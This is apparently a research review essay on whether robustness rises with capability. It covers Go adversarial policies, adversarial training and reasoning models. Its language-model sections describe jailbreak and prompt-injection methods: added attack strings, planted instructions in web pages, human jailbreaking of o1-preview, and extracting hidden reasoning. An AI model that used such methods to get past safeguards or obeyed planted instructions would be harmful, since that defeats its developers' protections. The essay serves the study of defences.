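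An ordinary ResNet-50 did badly even with the faintest pattern, but it came close to human performance after further training on pictures with such patterns. That training also helped with patterns of other shapes, but not with new colours. The network had learned to handle one kind of disturbance without gaining the general robustness that people have.

Reznik and colleagues asked whether classifiers with high robust accuracy categorise pictures as people do. They took pairs of the four robust models listed earlier and used an image generator to search for pictures that the two models labelled differently with high confidence. One model might call a picture a lion while the other called it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

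On pictures designed to make two models disagree, each of the four models matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of the other people who saw the same picture matched each person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four models had to average 50%, because every choice agreed with exactly one model in the pair. But no model did clearly better than the others, and one that categorised these pictures as people do would have scored far higher.

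Tests on 17 other robust models avoid this problem, because the team had not used those models to make the pictures. On average, their labels matched an individual person's 67.3% of the time, while two people's labels matched each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher clean or robust accuracy did not clearly match people better. Adversarial training constrains a model's answers only near ordinary pictures, and many of the generated pictures are probably far from those. A high RobustBench score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will label unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

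Some of the small changes to pictures that fooled the best network from Bartoldson's team also misled people. Reznik and colleagues cite several experiments in which pictures optimised to control adversarially trained networks also influenced human behaviour.

In all these cases, researchers used a network to find a harmful change and then showed the result to people. Directly attacking an individual's visual system is much harder, because nobody can compute its gradient. People may have weaknesses that such an attack would reveal, so existing comparisons could overstate how robust human vision is.

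## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Image classifiers may be fragile only because they are not good enough yet, since even the best ones still fail on some pictures that people find easy. The board game Go can test this explanation because the best Go programs have played better than any person for years. If superhuman ability made programs reliable, these programs should be very hard to trick.

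Go also avoids several complications of working with images. An attacker can only make legal moves, so researchers don't have to choose a perturbation budget, and the rules determine who has won. Developers train the programs specifically to win against opponents. Nobody could exploit a perfect player, so strength and robustness need not conflict as they do in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues.

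### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling the last empty point next to it.

KataGo, a free program that David Wu published in 2019, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the network estimates how promising each move is and how likely the player is to win. The search repeats three steps, often thousands of times per move:

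1. Follow a line of play from the current position, preferring moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far.
2. On reaching a position that the search has not yet examined, run the network on it.
3. Use the result to update the ratings of the moves that led there.

Researchers call each repetition of the search a visit. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network so that its move ratings match the search results and its predictions match who won. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

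### An attacker that amateurs can beat

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to stronger versions as the program began to win.

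The first attacker used a scoring technicality to win 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. A hand-written rule about when to pass stopped this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

The team trained a second attacker against KataGo with this rule added, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unmodified program at 4,096 visits per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later estimated KataGo's Elo rating with this much search at about 5,120. The highest rating any person had reached was 3,877. With that gap, the person would win about one game in 1,300. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

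The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect that the ring is in danger. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before it loses the ring. An amateur would avoid the loss by capturing the small group inside first.

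More search helped, but slowly:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Search has trouble with rings because the capture can be many moves ahead, and the network's mistaken estimates direct little of the search toward those moves.

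Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it still predicted their moves with KataGo's network. People were much better at transferring the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have used the strategy to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

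### New attackers against each defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. The original attacker gradually stopped winning, but after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo with this defence and tried two defences of their own. In one, a program and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they used a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large rings. The team then trained new attackers against each program.

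| Program | Weakness exploited | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
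| After nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last share is high because the team trained the transformer only briefly and because the figure includes the computation used to train the original attacker. Adapting that attacker to the transformer took less computation than training the transformer.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and the first ring attack in the table to its training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen to zero and the ring attacker's to 3%, but a new attacker with a larger ring won 75% of games. Pelrine imitated this larger ring by hand and beat KataGo's December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

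The nine-round defence had a similar problem. In each round the program quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it still beat the earlier ones. But each new attacker varied the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it. A person who knows how to beat one variant can almost certainly beat them all, but the program had to learn to beat each one separately. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, so most of the computation went into finding new attacks to learn from.

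The defence did make some attacks harder. A separately trained attacker, which used 5% as much computation as the program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

After nine rounds, the program was still far stronger than any person, but it was 107 Elo points weaker than the network it started from and lost to it in 66% of games. In preliminary tests, ordinary play often became much weaker when a fifth or more of the training data came from games against the attacker. This resembles the loss of accuracy from adversarial training on images. But the team also switched off several of KataGo's usual training features, so the defence may not explain the whole loss of strength. KataGo's own networks kept getting stronger while its developers devoted at most a few tenths of a percent of games to rings. The transformer was weaker than a convolutional network given the same computation,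 and needed 32,768 visits to match the best human players.

### Results since the three defences

Combining the two kinds of network seems to help more than replacing one with the other. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network with both convolutional and transformer layers that played better than the usual design and was less vulnerable to rings. The original attack's average probability of success fell from 70% to 24%. The same-problem claim predicts this kind of result, but the test used a known attack. Every defence that Tseng and colleagues broke had also done well against known attacks, and the 2024 paper leaves other attacks to future research.

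KataGo adopted transformers in 2026. *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but no tests on circular groups. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* mentions circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with.

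A Go program can be very strong in ordinary play and still be vulnerable to tricks. A match in July 2026 showed KataGo's ordinary strength. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one, but with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that Shin had said beforehand that it was impossible to beat AI in an even game. He won the deciding game by concentrating on territory, but was not confident of winning consistently even with the two stones.

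A month later the Chinese player Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said on a livestream that people can beat the best programs by playing "dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone handicap. The remark, reported in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), fits Pelrine's earlier result, but Ke did not say which programs or versions he meant. We can't infer from either event how well KataGo's 2026 networks would withstand a newly trained attacker.

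### A missing ability, or a gap that strength does not close

KataGo may simply lack amateurs' ability to judge rings. In a comment under *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, a post about the 2024 experiments, a KataGo developer explained that rings are rare in self-play, and that skill in other fights between large groups does not carry over to them well enough. Rings differ in size, in the stones inside them and in how many empty points each group has left. This allows so many combinations that many flaws remain, and each attacker settles on one or two of them. A program that judged every ring correctly would be both more reliable and better at Go, as we would expect if reliability and capability were the same problem.

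Results on small boards give this view some support. KataGo's lead developer considers Go on an 8 by 8 board tentatively solved, and none of the attackers that Tseng's team trained won there with a ring or a gift. But the attackers had trained little on such boards, so more training might have revealed a weakness.

But a program can become far stronger than any person and still lack an ability, because the gap barely affects ordinary measures of strength. Suppose a ring decides one in 10,000 games between two equally strong programs. If one of them learned to win all of those games, its rating would rise by less than 0.1 Elo points. But an attacker can make a ring decide nearly every game. Self-play does little to correct the flaw, because the program seldom meets an opponent that builds rings on purpose.

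Some evidence suggests that more training can make the problem worse. As Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer, it became stronger at ordinary Go but more vulnerable to two ring attackers. A small convolutional network trained for comparison showed the same pattern. But the attackers were fixed and had learned to beat fully trained programs, so the early networks may have withstood them while being vulnerable to other attacks. Similarly, an attack that worked on late versions of KataGo transferred poorly to an early one.

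*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) is an essay from FAR.AI, the nonprofit whose researchers worked on both sets of attacks. It accepts part of each view, naming incompetence as one of the main reasons current systems are vulnerable but arguing that greater capability does not guarantee robustness. It also forecasts when robustness will be solved.

If the programs lack the ability to judge rings correctly, that supports the limit version of the same-problem claim, since a perfect Go player would have that ability. This support is weak because any losing move can be attributed to a missing ability after the fact. Persistent flaws in superhuman programs count against the progress version's claim that making a program more capable makes it more reliable.

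One could test whether ordinary progress makes Go programs more reliable by training a series of increasingly strong programs without special practice on rings of stones, then training new attackers against each. If the computation an attacker needed to win half its games rose faster than the computation used to train the programs, progress would be making them more reliable. If it remained a small share of the programs' training computation, stronger programs would still be relatively easy to beat. The existing attacks can't answer the question because the programs differ in design and defences, and most of the attackers built on earlier ones.

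Another test would be to train a program on rings until new variants no longer fool it, and then look for unrelated flaws. A commenter under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* drew a similar distinction between a program with one or two faults that training could fix and one with endless faults. So far the evidence suggests many faults. Nine rounds of training did not exhaust the variants of the ring, and the gift attack exploits a different flaw. A KataGo developer found that the network's predictions in gift-attack positions stayed the same when the repetition rule changed, even though that rule decides the outcome.

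Nine rounds is a small number, and Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might expose such flaws without anyone designing an attack. If such training made a program both stronger in ordinary games and resistant to new attackers, it would be much better evidence that reliability and capability are the same problem than we have from any Go program so far.

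## Language models: robustness and consistency as ability rises

KataGo excels at a single game, while language models, the networks behind chatbots, get better at a wide range of tasks as developers enlarge them and give them more computation. They are therefore a more direct test of whether general ability brings reliability. Attackers can write inputs, often called jailbreaks, that make a model break its developer's rules, and developers now let models browse websites and read files written by strangers.

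### What size alone does

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how robustness changes with size in two families of models. The Pythia models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, and all learned from the same 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so they differ in little except size. The Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, were more capable, but their developers published less about the training. The team adapted the models to six tasks with two possible answers each:

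- whether an email is spam
- whether a film review is positive
- which of two AI conversations is more helpful
- which of two AI conversations is less harmful
- whether two passwords match
- which of two words is longer

The Qwen2.5 models did only the first four, along with a test of whether they refuse harmful requests.

The main attack adds a short string of text to an input and adjusts the string to cause a wrong answer. Howe and colleagues counted only inputs that a model classified correctly before the attack, so higher clean accuracy would not automatically raise the robustness score. The table shows results for the Pythia models on three tasks.

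| Task | Clean accuracy, smallest model | Clean accuracy, largest model | Effect of size on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 86.1% | 95.5% | Attack success fell from almost 100% to under 20% |
| Word length | 87.6% | 96.0% | None |
| Spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | Inconsistent |

On both the film review and word length tasks, the largest model made about a third as many errors on clean inputs as the smallest, but robustness improved greatly on one task and not at all on the other. On spam classification, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about 50 times smaller.

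Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed, except that larger models were consistently harder to attack in the test of harmful requests. Those models already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from it. Ren and colleagues (2024) compared existing language models and found that those trained with more computation tended to be easier to jailbreak.

### What adversarial training adds

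In each round of adversarial training, Howe's team attacked the current model, added 200 altered inputs to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to become equally robust, but more computation in total.

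The language models' clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually lowers it. The measurement used only 500 examples, so it could have missed a loss of a point or so. The kind of attack may also explain the difference. An attack on an image can change every pixel, which alters the faint patterns that help an ordinary network. The string added in a text attack leaves the original text intact, so a model can learn to ignore the string without losing anything it needs for the task.

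Moving the string gives this explanation some support. The team trained the models with the string at the end of the input. When they inserted it nine-tenths of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while some of the smaller ones gained little from further training. When they put it at the start, no model resisted it reliably. Greater size helped the models extend their defence only to an attack similar to the one they were trained on.

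This supports a limited form of the progress version of the same-problem claim, much as the evidence from image classifiers does. Larger models can benefit more from robustness training, but without it, greater size doesn't reliably make a model robust.

### How attack and defence costs compare

Attackers can also spend more. Howe's team found that the odds of success grow roughly as a power of the computation k that an attacker uses:

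p / (1 − p) = c × k^a

Here p is the probability of success, and c and a depend on the model and the task. If a were 0.5, raising the probability from 10% to 50% would take 81 times as much computation, because the odds would rise ninefold, from 1/9 to 1. Under this formula, more computation always raises the probability of success.

On the spam task, a small amount of adversarial training cut an attack's success rate from 50% to less than 10%. The attack used a millionth of the computation originally used to train the Pythia model, and the adversarial training used a hundred-thousandth.

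The team then asked how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one input. At every model size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. To illustrate, if the attacker's computation grew as the square root of the defender's, a hundredfold increase in the defender's would only increase the attacker's tenfold. However, the defender does the training once, while the attacker needs more computation for each new input.

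Larger models took more compute to attack for a given amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. The largest model in their study is small by today's standards, and they did not test whether the trend holds for the most capable systems.

### A classifier meant never to fail

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, an earlier project, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) aimed for much higher reliability on one narrow task. They used a harmless stand-in for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic: a language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and they trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. Most of the team worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

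They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Then, in three rounds, they replaced some of the excerpts with examples that had fooled it. Contractors wrote the first round of examples by hand, another language model paraphrased those examples for the second, and contractors wrote the third with a tool that suggested wording changes. The table compares the classifier before and after all three rounds.

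| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary test excerpts | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless excerpts rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

On this task, adversarial training doubled the effort needed to find a failure. Ordinary performance did not suffer, but it did not clearly improve. Two misses are too few to detect a modest change in either direction.

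Failures also remained easy to find with half an hour of searching. The contractors' later examples tended to be less blatant, but a team member afterwards found a blatant one in about 40 minutes. The team came to regard its first public account as too positive.

The team later attributed part of the failure to limited ability. Its classifier was small and had not learned the pattern in the roughly 6,000 adversarial examples that people had written. A model that doesn't understand that a passage describes an injury will let it through, and a much larger model would probably have missed fewer such passages. This fits the claim that reliability and capability are the same problem, but it also made the task a poor model of the dangers the team cared about most, such as a system breaking into a computer network. Only a capable system can do that, and making it more capable does not by itself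 make it refrain.

### More reasoning before an answer

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it use more computation for each answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and usually do better on hard problems when they write more of them. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning also protects these models from attack. They varied the amount of reasoning in two OpenAI models from 2024, o1-preview and o1-mini, and did no adversarial training for the tasks they tested.

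In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic or mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that an attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by 7. For a given amount of effort, the attacker's success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where the model looked up an answer on a web page containing planted instructions.

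When the attacker wanted the answer multiplied by 7, the attack became more successful as the model's reasoning first increased, then less successful as it increased much further. The team believes the initial rise occurred because a model with very little reasoning lacked the ability to carry out the attacker's instruction.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They collected 20 successful attacks at each of five reasoning levels, and the team then tested the model at each level with the 80 attacks found at the other four.

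| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level roughly doubled the number of attempts people needed, but they still succeeded after about 23. The three middle levels took nearly the same number of attempts, and the three highest were about equally resistant to attacks found elsewhere.

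Extra reasoning also improves ordinary performance, so these results are good evidence for the progress version in the direction from capability to reliability. The source of the capability also seems to matter, since Howe's team found no such dependable benefit from model size.

### Where more reasoning does not help

Extra reasoning gave little protection in automated tests of harmful requests where the rules were ambiguous. The automatic grader and the model's own rules sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was harmful, and Zaremba and colleagues report that even human judges often did. They list four conditions for a safe response:

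- The model can tell instructions apart from other text.
- Someone has written rules that cover the case.
- The model knows those rules.
- The model can apply them to unfamiliar cases.

Their experiments show that reasoning helps with the last of these. A more capable model cannot reliably follow a rule that its developers left unclear. Mądry saw the same difficulty with image classifiers.

Longer reasoning doesn't always help on individual inputs either. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often than usual in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest. Some of this reasoning went in unproductive loops. But these inputs may also have been harder to handle, so the extra length may not have caused the failures. Attackers could also sometimes get a model to reason less, which worked better against o1-mini than against o1-preview.

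Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller, openly available models can also become more robust by reasoning for longer. But when the attacker could see the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust. One possible explanation is that every visible step is another chance to reveal something harmful. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. Hiding the reasoning does not entirely remove the problem, since attackers may be able to extract it, and a model that uses software tools can do harm while it is still reasoning.

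### Reasoning about altered pictures

Reasoning helps less against attacks on language models that also accept pictures. One version of o1 misclassified 46% of a set of adversarially altered pictures, and still 39% at the highest level of reasoning tested. The pictures came from attacks on other models, so an attack designed for this one would probably have caused more errors.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that reasoning protects a model only if its training has already prepared it for inputs similar to the attacked one. A model that can't make out what a picture shows has little to reason about. They compared three related models on the same 200 pictures, with and without an attacker's changes of up to 16 colour levels.

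| Earlier adversarial training | Clean, no reasoning | Clean, reasoning | Attacked, no reasoning | Attacked, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Reasoning raised accuracy on clean pictures by about 10 points for every model. On attacked pictures, it added 6.5 points for the model without adversarial training, 9.5 with light training and 11 with heavy training. The team counted only the last two gains as statistically significant, but the difference between 6.5 and 11 points is only nine pictures. Two much larger models without adversarial training, with 72 and 90 billion parameters, gained 5 points or less on attacked pictures, so size did not make up for the lack of that training.

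The difference was clearer when the team attacked the three models directly with PGD and a budget of 64 colour levels. As a crude substitute for reasoning, the researchers added text that stated the right answer and told the model to trust it over the picture. With five copies of this text, the attack on the heavily trained model needed 63 steps on average instead of 25. For the model without adversarial training, the number rose only from 6 to 7. With a budget of 16 levels, the lightly trained model benefited too, which fits the idea that the text helps only if the attack doesn't take the input too far from what the model has seen in training.

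These results qualify the progress version. A general improvement in capability can make a model more robust, but the size of the gain may depend on earlier work aimed specifically at robustness. Even with reasoning, both adversarially trained models were still about 10 points less accurate on clean pictures than the model without such training. McDonald and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial training mainly for models used in security.

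### What the safeguards cost

A separate filter can leave the underlying model's abilities unchanged, but it may reject harmless outputs and use extra computation. Ziegler and colleagues' classifier rejected any continuation to which it assigned more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. At that threshold, it rejected 50% to 60% of the story-writing model's continuations, so the system had to generate an average of 2 to 2.5 for each one it kept.

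When readers compared filtered and unfiltered continuations, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The small loss depends on the task. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so the system can try another if the filter rejects one, but some questions have only one good answer. If a filter on a public chatbot rejected a quarter of harmless answers, as the injury classifier did with harmless excerpts, many people would find the chatbot useless.

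The team expected that developers could make the filter need much less computation by first training the story-writing model to avoid describing injuries. If that model were safe 99.9% of the time and shared most of its computation with the classifier, filtering might increase computation by only about 0.1%. The team did not test this.

Extra reasoning requires more computation for every answer, whereas adversarial training requires a large amount once, before release. Zaremba and colleagues point out that developers can reserve extra reasoning for high-stakes cases. This saves computation, but someone still has to recognise those cases.

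### Being right every time

Models can also be unreliable when nobody is attacking them. Most benchmarks record whether a model answers a question correctly once, which is little evidence of whether it will do so again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a benchmark that measures this. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary text and image questions covering 20 basic abilities. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

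Kelly's team tested 18 models. It reports that the five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

If a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly and its errors are independent, it will answer all five versions of a question correctly about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). If it instead always fails on the same 3% of questions, its consistency score will also be 97%. Kelly's team measured a drop to 86%, so at least some errors must depend on the wording or vary from one try to the next.

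Small error rates matter more when a model works as an agent on a task with many steps. If errors are independent and any one of them makes the task fail, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete only about 54% of 20-step tasks. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so their success rate may not fall this far.

Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of the wrong answers in the exam to errors in visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. Similarly, McDonald's team found that reasoning was of limited use against adversarial attacks when the model could not interpret the image properly.

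Google reports that the leading models improved significantly on the exam over the preceding six months. That is some evidence that reliability on simple questions rises with general ability, but the choice of questions may exaggerate the trend. Kelly and colleagues say they built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, which may put the models used for the selection at a disadvantage against later ones. A fairer comparison of successive models would use questions chosen without reference to any model's mistakes. Google is instead inviting the public to submit everyday questions that today's models get wrong, so any questions it adds will tend to put current models at the same disadvantage.

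## Whether robustness research counts as safety work or capability work

The participant in the 2018 online discussion who compared errors to red dots on a sheet was asking how far AI safety research differs from AI capability research. If adversarial vulnerability and test error were the same problem, work on either would advance both. The participant wrote that in the extreme version of this view, all advances in software are good and all advances in hardware are bad.

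The participant didn't endorse the extreme version, but thought improving machine-learning models was the most useful thing to do for safety. A well-calibrated model could detect when it was uncertain about what people wanted and ask them, so it wouldn't need a perfect picture of human values.

Another participant supported the premise with the sphere theorem and the results of Cubuk's team. Neither is strong support, because photographs are much less concentrated than points on a sphere and all of Cubuk's networks had some adversarial training. The distinction between software and hardware is also doubtful, because robust training takes so much computation that better hardware helps robustness too.

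### A rule against side effects on capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed nearly the opposite. They want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capability, preferably without changing capability.

Their reason is that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes but can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. By their reasoning, a method that raises only a model's robust accuracy clearly reduces risk, but one that also raises its general ability might not. They therefore ask researchers to measure how every new method affects both a safety metric, such as robust accuracy, and a proxy for general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy. They answer the objection that safety researchers need more capable systems to study by saying that plenty of other people are already building them.

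Most of this is argument rather than measurement. The one plot of data shows models' ability to recognise unfamiliar images. Among ordinary models, this ability rose with ImageNet accuracy, but some methods improved it without making the model much more accurate.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author applied the rule to adversarial robustness. They judged that general progress "barely" helps robustness and that robustness research on images seldom helps general progress. Their reason for the second judgment was that nearly all robustness methods for images don't raise clean accuracy, and adversarial training lowers it a lot. They were less sure about text, where training on human-written adversarial examples seems to make models more capable.

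The experiments on image classifiers mostly fit this judgement, although AdvProp raised clean accuracy and robust ImageNet models transferred better to other tasks. "Barely" is too strong for adversarially trained models, which benefited greatly from more images and larger networks. Adversarial examples did not clearly improve the ordinary performance of the text classifier that Ziegler's team trained to detect injuries, but that was one narrow task.

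Under this rule, the loss of accuracy counts in favour of robustness research, because a method that makes models less accurate is unlikely to advance capabilities. But it also gives developers a reason not to use the method, and the post lists the loss among the criticisms of the field.

In another online discussion, a critic of the rule named robustness as a clear example of safety work that also improves capability, and thought it would be a bad idea to avoid all such work. The critic worried that researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays in AI adoption. This is a judgement about a trade-off, and the critic offered no measurements either.

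### Measuring which benchmarks track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with data in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. They list arguments on both sides about robustness and call them all dubious. One is that making a person more resistant to poison does not make them more intelligent. Another, close to Maxwell's, is that small changes to pixels would not fool a superintelligent system.

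They measured how closely each safety benchmark follows general capability in three steps:

1. They tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled the results so that every benchmark had the same average and spread.
2. They calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 12 results that varies most from model to model. It captured about 71% of the variation. A model's value on this sum is its capability score.
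3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

ImageNet accuracy was the capability score for image classifiers, and a correlation below 40% counted as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Robustness benchmark | Inputs | Correlation with capability |
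|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Language questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, swapped words and similar changes | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word changes, aimed at newer models | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests inside prompts that people wrote | −31.4% |
| TAP | Harmful requests that another language model reworded | −42.8% |
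| GCG | Harmful requests with an added string of text | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Pictures altered by up to 8 colour levels | −41.8% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that some robustness benchmarks now mostly measure capability, while tests using jailbreaks and gradient attacks measure something else. The older language benchmarks consist of fixed inputs that fooled earlier models, and better models get more of them right. The alterations in AdvGLUE hardly matter, since the same kinds of questions without them had a 61.7% correlation with capability.

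The negative figures are harder to interpret. The team tested ordinary models on ImageNet-A but almost only adversarially trained ones on PGD. Of the 64 networks in the PGD list, 52 use one of four designs, trained with different perturbation budgets. The −41.8% therefore mostly reflects the accuracy lost through adversarial training, which usually grows with the budget, and is weak evidence about whether better designs are more robust.

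Another possible cause of the jailbreak figures is that weak models pass the tests because they can't carry out the harmful requests. The team also tested base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots. The correlation for base models was −65.5% even when the harmful request came without any jailbreak. It was only −18.2% for chat models, so growing ability to do harm probably explains less of their results.

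Calibration is another part of reliability, and whether improving it counts as safety or capability work depends on how it is measured. The Brier score, a common measure, was 95.5% correlated with chat models' accuracy on a large set of exam questions, because it mixes calibration with accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone was 20.1% correlated with accuracy. A developer who uses the Brier score could therefore report better calibration just by releasing a more accurate model.

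These correlations bear on only one direction of the progress version of the same-problem claim, which is whether a safety score is likely to rise as models become more capable. They do not show whether robustness research makes models more capable, which is the subject of Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule. Hendrycks also had the idea for the 2024 study, so the two works are not independent judgements.

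Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that scaling alone won't solve. They would also judge a robustness technique partly by whether it makes robustness rise with scale, since researchers could then move on to other problems. Adversarial training of language models partly meets this standard, because larger models needed fewer rounds of it than smaller ones to become equally robust.

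### FAR.AI's forecast and the danger to helper models

FAR.AI's researchers expect robustness to keep lagging behind capability. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives their subjective odds on when researchers will solve the robustness problem, relative to the arrival of transformative AI. That term usually means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.

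| When researchers solve robustness | Odds | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% | A sudden insight, or gradual progress alongside capability |
| After transformative AI | 45% | Much more money for defence, and AI that speeds up research |
| Never | 35% | Advances that help attackers as much as defenders |

FAR.AI's researchers set a low bar for "solved", requiring only that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A system that an attacker could trick into giving up 10% more in a trade would still pass. They base their forecast on the slow progress with image classifiers, the failures of superhuman Go programs and the classifier that Ziegler's team could not make fully reliable. They also use cryptography to argue that defenders may eventually win. People broke ciphers for centuries, but an encryption standard from 2001 has so far withstood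 intense study. None of this evidence yields the particular numbers in the forecast.

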